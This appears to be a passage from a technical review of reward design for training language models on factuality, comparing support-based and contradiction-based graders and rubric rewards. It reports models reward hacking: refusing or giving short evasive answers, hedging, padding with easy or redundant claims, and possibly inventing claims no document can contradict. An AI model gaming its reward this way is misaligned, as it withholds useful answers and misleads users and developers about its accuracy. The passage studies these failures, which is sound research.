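Instead of removing documents, a developer can change the rule for claims the documents don't settle. Two experiments published in 2025 used opposite rules. Researchers at Peking University and the electronics company Xiaomi rewarded an answer only if documents supported every claim in it. A team at the University of Washington and Ai2, a non-profit institute, failed an answer only if documents contradicted it. The Washington model kept nearly all its correct claims, while the Peking models usually lost many of theirs. But the experiments differ in other ways that could explain much of the gap.

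### Requiring support for every claim

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small reasoning models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. Some training questions were short and had a known answer, and others asked about a long web text that came with the question.

The models had to write another set of long answers from memory. The researchers took trivia questions that MiMo-7B had answered correctly in some but not all of eight attempts, and had a language model use search results to write a broader question from each. In their example, a question about who won the 2008 men's final at Wimbledon becomes a request to introduce Rafael Nadal and explain the nickname "The King of Clay". The grader saw the search results, but a model answering the question did not, so it had no way to check whether a correct fact about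 Nadal appeared in them.

The grader, GPT-OSS-120B, labels each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not in need of a source. The grading prompt gives the example of a reference that describes apples as red fruits and bananas as yellow ones. "Bananas are green" is contradictory, "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported, and "Enjoy your fruit!" needs no source. A single unsupported or contradictory sentence fails the whole answer, so the reward treats unreferenced claims the same as false ones. The prompt also tells the grader not to use world knowledge and to label a sentence "unsupported" by default unless it finds "a clear, indisputable excerpt", so the sentence about banana prices would fail the answer even if it were true.

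Opinions, questions and disclaimers need no source, so a model isn't penalized for using them to hedge. It could replace several risky claims about a person's childhood with "I am not certain about the details of her early life" and still pass. The instructions don't cover a sentence such as "She may have been born in Leeds", which a grader could treat either as a disclaimer or as a claim to check.

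The reward for a long answer is

$$r=A-0.2F-0.2T$$

*A* is 1 if every sentence passes and 0 otherwise, and *F* is 1 if the answer has formatting errors. *T*, a penalty for thin answers, is 0 for a rich answer, 0.5 for one with some extra information and 1 for one that gives only what the question requires.

### Why all-or-nothing scoring makes detail expensive

If the grader accepts each claim with probability *a*, independently of the others, an answer with *n* claims passes with probability *a*ⁿ.

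| Claims in the answer | Chance of passing if *a* = 0.90 | Chance of passing if *a* = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| 15 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.40 |

Going from five claims to fifteen cuts the chance of passing by almost two thirds when each claim has a 90% chance of being accepted, but by only about a quarter when each has a 97% chance.

The penalty for thin answers is too small to offset the advantage of making fewer claims unless the grader accepts nearly every claim. Suppose an answer with five claims gets the full penalty of 0.2 and one with fifteen claims gets none. If the grader accepts 90% of claims, the short answer averages 0.39 and the long one 0.21. At 97%, the short answer averages 0.66 and the long one 0.63. The long answer scores higher at 98%, with 0.74 to 0.70.

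Almost no detailed answer to a hard question can pass. Only 19% of the claims in MiMo-7B's original biographies were correct, and at that rate an answer with three claims would pass less than 1% of the time. The passing answers that GRPO can reinforce on such questions are therefore mostly refusals. Wang and colleagues limited this problem by choosing trivia questions that MiMo-7B could sometimes answer, but a broad question still requires more facts than the trivia question it is based on.

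### Correct claims lost in training

The models became more accurate and much briefer. The table shows results before and after training for the version where the grader checked only the final answer, not the reasoning. The last two columns come from multiplying the number of claims by their accuracy.

| Model and test | Claims per answer | Claim accuracy | Correct claims | Incorrect claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
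| MiMo-7B, FACTS Grounding | 14.2 → 6.2 | 85.2% → 95.4% | 12.1 → 5.9 | 2.1 → 0.3 |
| MiMo-7B, FActScore | 19.7 → 9.6 | 19.1% → 32.7% | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 6.5 |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 23.3 → 15.9 | 84.7% → 90.5% | 19.7 → 14.4 | 3.6 → 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, FACTS Grounding | 8.5 → 4.5 | 83.6% → 92.6% | 7.1 → 4.2 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, FActScore | 16.6 → 5.2 | 28.7% → 52.2% | 4.8 → 2.7 | 11.8 → 2.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 22.6 → 11.2 | 89.9% → 96.2% | 20.3 → 10.8 | 2.3 → 0.4 |

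How many correct claims the model lost in gaining this accuracy depended on how often it had been right to begin with. On FActScore, MiMo-7B lost 0.6 correct claims and 9.5 incorrect ones per biography, which most readers would welcome. On FACTS Grounding, it lost 6.2 correct claims and only 1.8 incorrect ones.

Gaps in the reference can't explain the loss on FACTS Grounding, because the user supplies the document and asks for an answer based on it. The more likely cause is a reward that fails the whole answer for one bad claim and gives little credit for detail. Some of the lost claims may have been padding, though, and the researchers don't report how many of the shorter answers still did what the user asked.

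A strict support rule evidently doesn't always reduce correct content. In another version, the models also wrote a summary of their reasoning, which the grader checked. Qwen3-4B then made 8.0 claims per biography with 75.7% accuracy, or about 6.1 correct claims, compared with 4.8 before training. However, the test had only 100 biographies, and the same version lost correct claims on the other two tests.

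Refusals account for part of the improvement. Wang and colleagues checked by hand and found that the trained Qwen3-4B refused about 30% of the FActScore requests and the trained MiMo-7B about 20%. Their whole-answer accuracy counts a refusal with no claims as correct. On this measure, MiMo-7B rose from 1.0% to 21.2% on FActScore and Qwen3-4B from 5.0% to 44.0%. If those refusal rates apply to the versions in the table, refusals explain nearly all of MiMo-7B's gain. For every 100 requests, Qwen3-4B would have given a fully correct biography in about 14 of the 70 it attempted, which is still better than its 5 in 100 before training.

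Refusing may be the best response when a model knows almost nothing about a person, and it was also the easiest behaviour to learn. On short trivia questions, where a refusal earned 0.1 points and a correct answer earned 1, MiMo-7B's rate of wrong answers fell quickly in the first 40 training steps, while its accuracy rose mainly after that.

### Attempts to restore the detail

The researchers call the short, evasive answers reward hacking, meaning that the models raised their scores without doing what the developers wanted. The researchers tried two alternatives to the penalty for thin answers.

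One reward gave an extra point if a judge model found the new answer more informative than one from the original model. This didn't meaningfully increase the number of claims. Wang and colleagues suspect that the original answers contained so many errors that the judge kept preferring the shorter answers, despite instructions to ignore accuracy.

The other alternative rewarded the number of claims in an answer relative to the number in the original model's answer. Answers became longer late in training, but this method had the lowest accuracy of the three on all three tests. The bonus counts false claims as well as true ones, so a model can increase it by guessing. A bonus for supported claims only, like the detail term in the Meta experiment, would at least not reward rejected claims.

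A year later, the same group (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) again trained Qwen3-4B with a reward that required support for every sentence, this time without a penalty for thin answers. *From Refuse to Richness* also reports the same training on a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In early runs, the DeepSeek model's answers shrank sharply within a few steps. The researchers then gave a fixed penalty to any answer too short to judge, but claims per answer, averaged over four tests, still fell from 16.0 to 11.7 for Qwen3-4B and from 19.4 to about 9 for the DeepSeek model. The habit of saying less also affected creative writing. A judge preferred the original Qwen3-4B's pieces to those of a fixed competitor 21% of the time, but preferred the trained model's only 11% of the time.

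The 2026 training changed how unreferenced claims were handled. Half of the questions came without a document, and for these the grader could fall back on its own knowledge. This may explain a difference in Qwen3-4B's results between the two studies. On FACTS Grounding, where the document comes with the question, the number of claims fell by roughly half in both studies. On LongFact, where the model answers from memory, it fell by half in 2025 but by only 13% in 2026, from 23.1 to 20.1.

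One would expect this if gaps in the documents had caused part of the earlier loss, but the evidence is weak because the studies also used different questions and penalties. In the 2026 study, the DeepSeek model still lost about 40% of its claims on LongFact, and Qwen3-4B lost about half of the claims in the biographies it wrote from memory.

### Failing only contradicted answers

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B on real user requests to OpenAI's models. They used the original model's answer to each request as a Google query, saved up to ten of the resulting pages, and discarded requests with fewer than three saved pages.

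During training, a search program picks the eight saved passages that best match the new answer. Another model, Qwen3-32B, compares them with the whole answer at once instead of splitting it into claims. The reward is 0 if it finds a contradiction and 1 otherwise. Qwen3-32B is instructed to give full marks to information missing from the documents, as long as nothing in them conflicts with it, and the instructions include the sentence "Omitting information is not a factual error." Checking the whole answer at once made training two to four times faster than checking each claim.

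This rule makes detailed answers much more likely to pass. Let *p* again be the share of claims that are true and *c* the coverage, and let *d* be the probability that the documents contradict a false claim. If the grader makes no mistakes, the chance that it accepts a claim is

$$a_{\text{support}}=pc,\qquad a_{\text{contradiction}}=1-(1-p)d$$

Suppose that 95% of a model's claims are true, and that the documents support 95% of the true claims and contradict 60% of the false ones. The support rule accepts about 90% of claims and the contradiction rule accepts 97%, as in the earlier table. An answer with fifteen claims therefore passes 21% of the time under the support rule and 63% of the time under the contradiction rule.

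46% of such answers contain no errors. The support rule fails more than half of these error-free answers. The contradiction rule passes all of them, but more than a quarter of the answers it passes contain at least one error.

The table compares this reward with a graded one, the share of claims that VeriScore marks as supported. The first four columns of figures show hallucination rates, so lower is better. WildHallucination tests long answers about real people, places and things. PopQA contains short factual questions and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and the model may answer "I don't know" on either. For AlpacaEval, higher is better.

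| Model and reward | Biographies | WildHallucination | PopQA | GPQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 76.2% | 47.6% | 71.2% | 50.0% | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, share of supported claims | 51.7% | 29.5% | 43.6% | 41.1% | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, no contradiction | 45.8% | 29.2% | 26.8% | 28.3% | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, original | 81.9% | 50.5% | 82.2% | 55.1% | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, share of supported claims | 61.1% | 32.6% | 73.0% | 51.3% | 38.4 |
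| Qwen3-4B, no contradiction | 46.5% | 28.9% | 46.6% | 37.3% | 43.0 |

Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score fell by 1.4% with the contradiction reward and by 22.8% with the support-based reward. The smaller model also scored higher with the contradiction reward, but the gap was narrower.

Biographies became much shorter under the contradiction reward too, going from 30.0 claims to 13.6. But the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, while rejected claims fell from 21.2 to 5.0. Length alone therefore doesn't show how informative an answer is.

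On PopQA, the trained Qwen3-8B declined to answer 55% of the questions, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22% to 40%, but the share of all questions it answered correctly fell slightly. When the researchers told it to guess anyway, it did as well as the original model, so it had not lost the knowledge.

### Why short answers and refusals did not take over

Under the contradiction rule, "I don't know" always earns the full reward, and so does an answer with one safe claim. The main safeguard against this is a second part of the training objective, a penalty for moving away from the original model, like the one in the entailment study by Roit and colleagues. If *π*₀ is the probability that the original model gives an answer and *β* is the weight of this penalty, the best possible model gives each answer with probability

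$$\pi(\text{answer})\propto\pi_0(\text{answer})\,e^{r/\beta}$$

Because *r* can only be 0 or 1, this multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor. If the original model was twenty times as likely to answer a question correctly as to decline it, the ideal trained model would be too. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Chen, Asai and colleagues describe this as preserving the distribution of error-free responses.

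Short answers still have an advantage because they pass more often. Suppose the original model makes five claims in half its answers and fifteen in the other half. If only passing answers are kept, the short ones make up 74% of them when each claim has a 90% chance of being accepted, and 58% when that chance is 97%. A more lenient rule therefore weakens the pressure to be brief, even when the reward is all-or-nothing.

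Real training also doesn't follow the formula exactly. When Chen, Asai and colleagues tested a penalty weight of 0.001, the model exploited the reward by giving very short, uninformative answers. A weight of 0.003 prevented this. In theory, neither weight would change the relative odds of two passing answers, so the reward depends on careful tuning that its formula doesn't explain.

### Other differences between the experiments

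Wang and colleagues removed the penalty for moving away from the original model. The Washington team saw a collapse when this penalty was weak, which suggests that removing it could explain much of the brevity in the Peking experiment, whatever the rule for unreferenced claims. The teams also used different graders, training questions and tests.

The two rewards in the Washington experiment are easier to compare, because the researchers applied both to the same starting models. But the rewards differ both in whether they require support or only an absence of contradiction, and in whether they give partial credit or are all-or-nothing. The researchers also tried some of the other combinations.

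| | Partial credit | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Requires support | AlpacaEval fell sharply | Not tested in this form; a version that passed answers with at least half their claims supported also lowered AlpacaEval |
| Punishes only contradiction | AlpacaEval fell, with less relevant answers | AlpacaEval nearly unchanged |

Leniency towards unreferenced claims was not enough on its own for the reward in the lower left cell. That reward was based on the share of claims that the documents did not contradict, and the model responded by adding correct but less relevant statements. Chen, Asai and colleagues credit their result to judging the answer as a whole and to the all-or-nothing score, not to the more lenient rule.

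Partial credit makes padding worthwhile, as the Meta experiment suggested. Under all-or-nothing scoring, an answer that contains a contradiction fails however many other claims it makes, and each added claim could introduce a contradiction.

All-or-nothing scoring is not enough either. Wang and colleagues compared it with partial credit, requiring support in both cases, and found that partial credit made claims only marginally more accurate. Their all-or-nothing version still made the models much briefer. Most plausibly, the two features complement each other. All-or-nothing scoring discourages padding, but detailed answers can survive it only if the grader accepts nearly every true claim. The missing experiment in the upper right cell would test this, provided it used the same penalty for moving away from the original model.

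The training schedule also complicates the comparison. Chen, Asai and colleagues trained with the support-based reward for 1,000 steps and with the contradiction reward typically for 2,000, because more training with the support-based reward harmed general performance. They also decided when to stop partly by checking the same benchmarks they use to report general performance, so the small change in AlpacaEval may be slightly too favorable.

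*Only Say What You Know* found much less difference between the two rewards. It trained five models with each reward and graded them on five sets of questions. For each model, average precision under the two rewards differed by at most 2.4 points and recall by at most 1.9. Under either reward, Llama 3.1 8B's precision barely changed, while its recall rose from 68% to about 81%. The paper's support-based reward included terms for detail and relevance, which may have prevented the damage that the Washington team saw.

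However, in this comparison both rewards mostly had little effect on the Qwen models. Qwen3-8B's precision on biographies went from 30.7% to 29.6% after training with the contradiction reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues had reported a rise from 23.8% to 54.2% for the same model. The later study makes the size of the benefit uncertain, but it doesn't refute the original result because it used different training questions and a different grader.

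### Inventions that no document mentions

The contradiction rule is weak because it accepts any false claim that the documents don't address. The Wikipedia article on Clara Venn, the invented botanist, gives her birth year as 1874, so a grader with that article would fail an answer that gave 1871. It would rightly pass the true but unreferenced claim that she taught at a village school, but it would also pass the claim that she kept bees and quarrelled with her publisher, even if the model had made it up. For an obscure person, *d* may be close to zero, in which case the rule accepts almost every claim.

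If a reward punishes only contradiction, a model could improve its reward by shifting its errors to subjects that no document covers. It could also give vague answers, since a document that gives someone's birth year as 1874 doesn't contradict "born in the nineteenth century".

Errors may also escape the check more easily in long answers. The grader receives only eight passages of 512 tokens each, however many claims the answer contains. The saved pages came from a search based on another model's answer, so they are less likely to cover a detail that only the new answer mentions. Chen, Asai and colleagues argue that the saved pages still give a high chance of exposing errors.

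Their evaluation is somewhat reassuring because it uses a stricter rule than the training did. A different model looks for support for each claim in ten short passages about the subject, and the hallucination rate counts every unsupported claim, including those the passages don't contradict. A model also gains less by hedging than under the Peking grader, because this grader is instructed to include the factual content of phrases such as "may be" when extracting claims. The number of unsupported claims fell by about three quarters, when it should have risen if the model had learned to fill its biographies with inventions that can't be checked.

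The same strictness means that the hallucination rates measure how often claims lack support in the passages, not how often they are false. Some of the 5.0 rejected claims per biography are probably true but missing from the passages, and others may be inventions that the training reward did not penalize. Someone would have to look up the claims to tell which are true.

The choice of training requests may also have kept the problem small. Discarding requests with fewer than three saved pages removed many of the subjects on which a model could make up claims freely. A developer who applied the reward to little-known people, internal company matters or very recent events would have far fewer documents to check claims against.

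## Rubrics that ignore whatever they do not list

Many questions have no single right answer and no document that settles what a good answer should contain. For these, developers often use a *rubric*, a list of things that a good answer to one particular question should include. The reward is the weighted share of the items that the answer covers:

$$R=\frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here *w_j* is the weight of item *j*, and *s_j* is 1 if a judge model finds that the answer covers the item and 0 otherwise. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) presents this as an extension of training on problems with one checkable answer, which work like single-item rubrics.

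Unlike closed-world scoring, this convention leaves the score unchanged when a claim matches nothing on the list, even if the claim is false. Suppose a rubric for the question "Who was Clara Venn?" gives five points for saying that she was a botanist, three for her birth in Leeds and two for her discovery of a new moss. A model answers, "Clara Venn was a botanist born in Leeds. She studied plants all her life. She taught at a village school. She kept bees." The reward is 0.8. The model invented the claim that she kept bees, but removing it would not change the reward. Guessing that she discovered a moss would raise the reward to 1, and a wrong guess would not have lowered it. The reward therefore encourages the model to add any claim that might match an item, including doubtful claims that a precision reward would discourage.

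### Training on a rubric alone

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, used GRPO with this reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The questions came from RubricHub, a dataset with rubrics written by language models, and included 12,519 on medicine and 19,806 on science. The researchers trained a separate model on each subject.

GPT-5.4 then graded the answers to 1,391 other medical questions. It also compared each answer with the original model's, this time without seeing the rubric. The researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

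Recall, the weighted share of rubric items covered, soon levelled off, while the answers kept getting longer and worse. On the medical questions, recall rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, but precision, here the share of sentences that are both true and necessary, fell from 46.6% to 25.5%. The average answer grew from 2,432 characters to 9,195, probably close to the 2,000-token limit. GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model's answers only 3.1% of the time, and 7.1% on HealthBench. The paper's abstract gives these figures as 10.6% and 22.1%, but its results table lists those numbers for a different method, OnlineRubrics, which adds items to the rubric during training.

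Asked whether allergies cause coughing, the trained model answered, signed off with "Stay well!", and then started again several times, listing many of the same medicines. The change was milder in science, where answers grew from 2,673 to 4,453 characters and won 38.6% of comparisons. In one science answer, the model correctly calculated the work done by a force, then added a "verification" that contradicted the result.

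### Why the answers get worse

Rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) sorted 12,956 RubricHub items and found that 90.2% of the weight rewards an answer for containing something, while only 8.6% rewards it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. They also trained the same model on the same medical data with a different judge. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. Answers that covered more items also tended to be longer, though the researchers note that this correlation doesn't establish the cause.

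*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to adding up items instead. Under a sum, a reminder to drink water can count as much as the decision to send a patient to hospital, so a model can make up for missing the decision by adding easy advice. When Qwen3-4B was trained on medical rubrics, its score on physicians' criteria that it had not trained on fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Halving the length limit in training made answers 42% shorter but raised the score only to 27.1. Grouping the same items, and counting a group only if the answer met every item in it, raised the score to 34.9.

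That result doesn't rule out harm from padding, because a shorter limit doesn't ensure that a model keeps the right sentences. It does suggest that a simple length penalty would not be enough.

Weak judges add to the problem. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) graded a medical model throughout training with both the training judge and a stronger one. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Ignoring some rubric items at random at each step reduced this decline, probably because the model could no longer rely on one trick to satisfy the same item every time.

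Training on rubrics does not always make answers longer. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), training on human-written rubrics cut the average answer from 683 tokens to 425, and training on the study's own, more general rubrics cut it to 364.

Some developers now correct test scores for length. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) uses a formula that, on the hard version of HealthBench, deducts about 7.8 points out of 100 for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters, so it lost roughly 16 points. This discourages padding, but the formula deducts as much for a useful sentence as for a useless one of the same length.

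### How FORK scores an answer

Ryu and colleagues' remedy, FORK, adds precision to the reward. A language model first splits the answer into units of about one sentence, leaving out greetings and headings. For each rubric item that the answer covers, the grader finds the units that help cover it. Each of these items is worth one credit, regardless of its weight, and the credit is split equally among those units. A unit that helps cover several items receives a share from each.

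The grader then looks at the question and the credits, sets a threshold, and counts units below it as unnecessary. Repetition lowers a unit's credit because sentences that make the same point share it.

Separately, the grader judges whether each unit is factually correct, using the question and its own knowledge but not the rubric. Precision, *P*, is the share of units that are both necessary and correct. If *R* is recall as defined above, the reward is

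$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2P+R}$$

When *β* is 1, this is the ordinary F1, and a higher *β* gives recall more weight.

The table applies this to the answer about Clara Venn, assuming that the grader sets the threshold at 0.6 and judges every fact correctly.

| Unit | Items covered | Credit | Necessary | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was a botanist born in Leeds | botanist, Leeds | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | yes | yes |
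| She studied plants all her life | botanist | 0.5 | no | yes |
| She taught at a village school | none | 0 | no | yes |
| She kept bees | none | 0 | no | no |

Only one unit in four counts, so precision is 0.25. Recall is still 0.8, and the reward is 0.38. Deleting the invented bees would raise the reward to 0.47.

### What FORK changed

The table shows results on the medical questions. The last column is for HealthBench, and both win rates are against the original model.

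| Reward | Recall | Precision | Length in characters | Win rate | HealthBench win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – | – |
| Rubric alone | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| Judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% | 71.6% |
| FORK, judge decides necessity directly | 33.8% | 47.7% | 4,312 | 44.0% | 63.4% |
| FORK, *β* = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% | 74.1% |

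Compared with the rubric alone, FORK made answers 2.6 times shorter and lowered recall by about three points. With *β* at 1.25, recall matched the rubric alone at 35.8%, and answers were still 2.1 times shorter.

Simpler changes to the rubric did little. Adding two general items, which required every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct, left answers at 8,457 characters and the win rate at 4.3%. Two items carry little weight in a long list. Averaging precision and recall, instead of combining them with F1, reduced recall to 26.2%, because high precision could make up for low recall.

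*ConRub-Med* (2026) tried a smaller change, giving negative credit for incorrect content. This produced the shortest answers of the versions it compared and raised the average score on medical tests from 49.3 to 51.5.

The win rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. Under the main instructions, the judge must rate conciseness and prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several errors. One version of FORK replaced the credits with criteria that a model had written for each question before training. It won 21% of comparisons under the main instructions and 89% under a different set. Under the different set, full FORK won 84.8% and the version without credits won 84.6%, so the credit system's advantage in the table almost disappeared. The evidence that rewarding precision helps is therefore stronger than the evidence for using credits to decide what is necessary.

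### True and useful points missing from the rubric

FORK doesn't use the rubric to decide whether a claim is true, but it does use it to decide whether the claim is necessary. Under its grading instructions, a unit with no rubric credit "is never necessary". The claim about Clara Venn's teaching is true, and a reader might well want to know it, but deleting it would raise the reward from 0.38 to 0.47, just as deleting the bees would. FORK therefore brings back the closed-world penalty for any point the rubric's writers left out.

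The check for correctness could also penalize obscure truths. The grader can label a claim "uncertain" if it can't confirm the claim from its own knowledge, and the formula gives credit only for correct claims. This implies that uncertain claims count as failures, which would make the grader's knowledge another incomplete reference.

Most of the reported tests would not reveal the loss of useful points that the rubric doesn't list. Recall on the RubricHub questions counts only listed items. For precision, GPT-5.4 is given the rubric when it judges whether a sentence is necessary, though its instructions let it accept unlisted points. The researchers also tested the credit system by deleting the units it marked as unnecessary from 40 answers. This removed 40% of all units with almost no loss of recall, but deleting a useful unlisted point can't lower recall.

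Rubrics from other sources are a better test, because they may list points that the training rubrics lacked. If FORK taught a model to leave out useful content, it should lose more recall on these than on RubricHub. The results are mixed:

| Questions | Original model | Rubric alone | FORK |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricHub, medicine | 22.6% | 35.7% | 32.5% |
| HealthBench | 13.4% | 25.9% | 25.2% |
| RubricHub, science | 27.3% | 31.4% | 30.4% |
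| ResearchQA | 48.3% | 64.4% | 58.9% |

In medicine, FORK lost less recall on the outside rubrics. In science, it lost one point of recall on RubricHub but 5.5 points on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. The science result would be expected if FORK discouraged useful content the rubrics didn't list, but the tests also differ in other ways. Even there, FORK covered much more than the original model.

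Comparisons without a rubric could in principle also reveal the loss. GPT-5.4 rated FORK's medical answers 5.7 out of 7 for completeness, compared with 5.3 for a model trained on the rubric alone and 4.8 for the original model. These scores are reassuring, but judges often overlook what an answer leaves out. In the ClaimDiff-RL experiments on image captions, a judge without a reference found only about half as many missing facts as a judge with one.

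A more direct test would be to hide a fifth of the rubric items during training, then check whether a model trained with FORK covers the hidden items less often than one trained with the ordinary reward. Physicians could also read the sentences that FORK counts as unnecessary and mark the useful ones.

### Partial credit for unlisted details

A reward can also give partial credit for true details that the reference doesn't list. Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*, split a caption into claims and check each one against the video. In the precision part of their reward, a supported claim gets full credit if it matches the reference caption and half credit if it doesn't appear there, while an unsupported claim gets none. If six of a caption's ten claims match the reference, two are supported but unlisted, and two are unsupported,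 precision is 0.7.

Unlisted details also earn half credit towards recall, but only up to the number of reference claims that the caption missed. Gao and colleagues found that, without this cap, the model could raise its score by adding correct but redundant details, as can also happen when models are rewarded for supported claims. On one test of video descriptions, precision rose from 33% to 48% after training, while recall fell from 38% to 36%.

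As with image captions, the grader needs something to check details against when the rubric does not list them. For medical answers, it would also have to decide whether a true detail was useful.

### Adding items during training

Another approach adds missing points to the rubric as they appear in the model's answers. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) introduces OnlineRubrics, which compares eight pairs of answers to each question at every training step. Each pair contains one answer from the current model and one from an earlier version. A language model finds differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new weighted items.

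On AlpacaEval, the original model won 30.0% of comparisons. Training on fixed human-written rubrics raised this to 46.4%, and OnlineRubrics raised it to 55.0%. After a correction for answer length, the figures were 28.2%, 28.0% and 30.4%, so most of the improvement came with longer answers.

New rubric items based on answers can reward errors, as one of the researchers' examples shows. A rubric for detecting carbon dioxide gives credit for saying that the gas turns limewater milky. The researchers regret that the rubric would overlook an answer's additional claim that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which they consider useful. But that claim is false, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky.

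*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) reduces this risk by taking the documents that the answering model found in its searches and giving them to the model that writes new rubric items. The second model adds positive items for useful new content and negative ones for bad behavior, such as copying passages word for word to improve citation scores. To limit the amount of grading, the system keeps only the added items that best separate good answers from bad ones. Without these changing rubrics, average scores were up to two points lower.

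Both methods resemble the enlarged lists of faults in code review, except that no person checks the new items. They also cannot add a point until an answer has mentioned it.

Lengthening a rubric doesn't increase the penalty for padding. In Ryu and colleagues' medical experiment, OnlineRubrics had the highest recall, 38.7%, but its answers still averaged 8,736 characters. OnlineRubrics might work better with FORK, because a useful point would earn credit as necessary once it was in the rubric. Ryu and colleagues did not test that combination.
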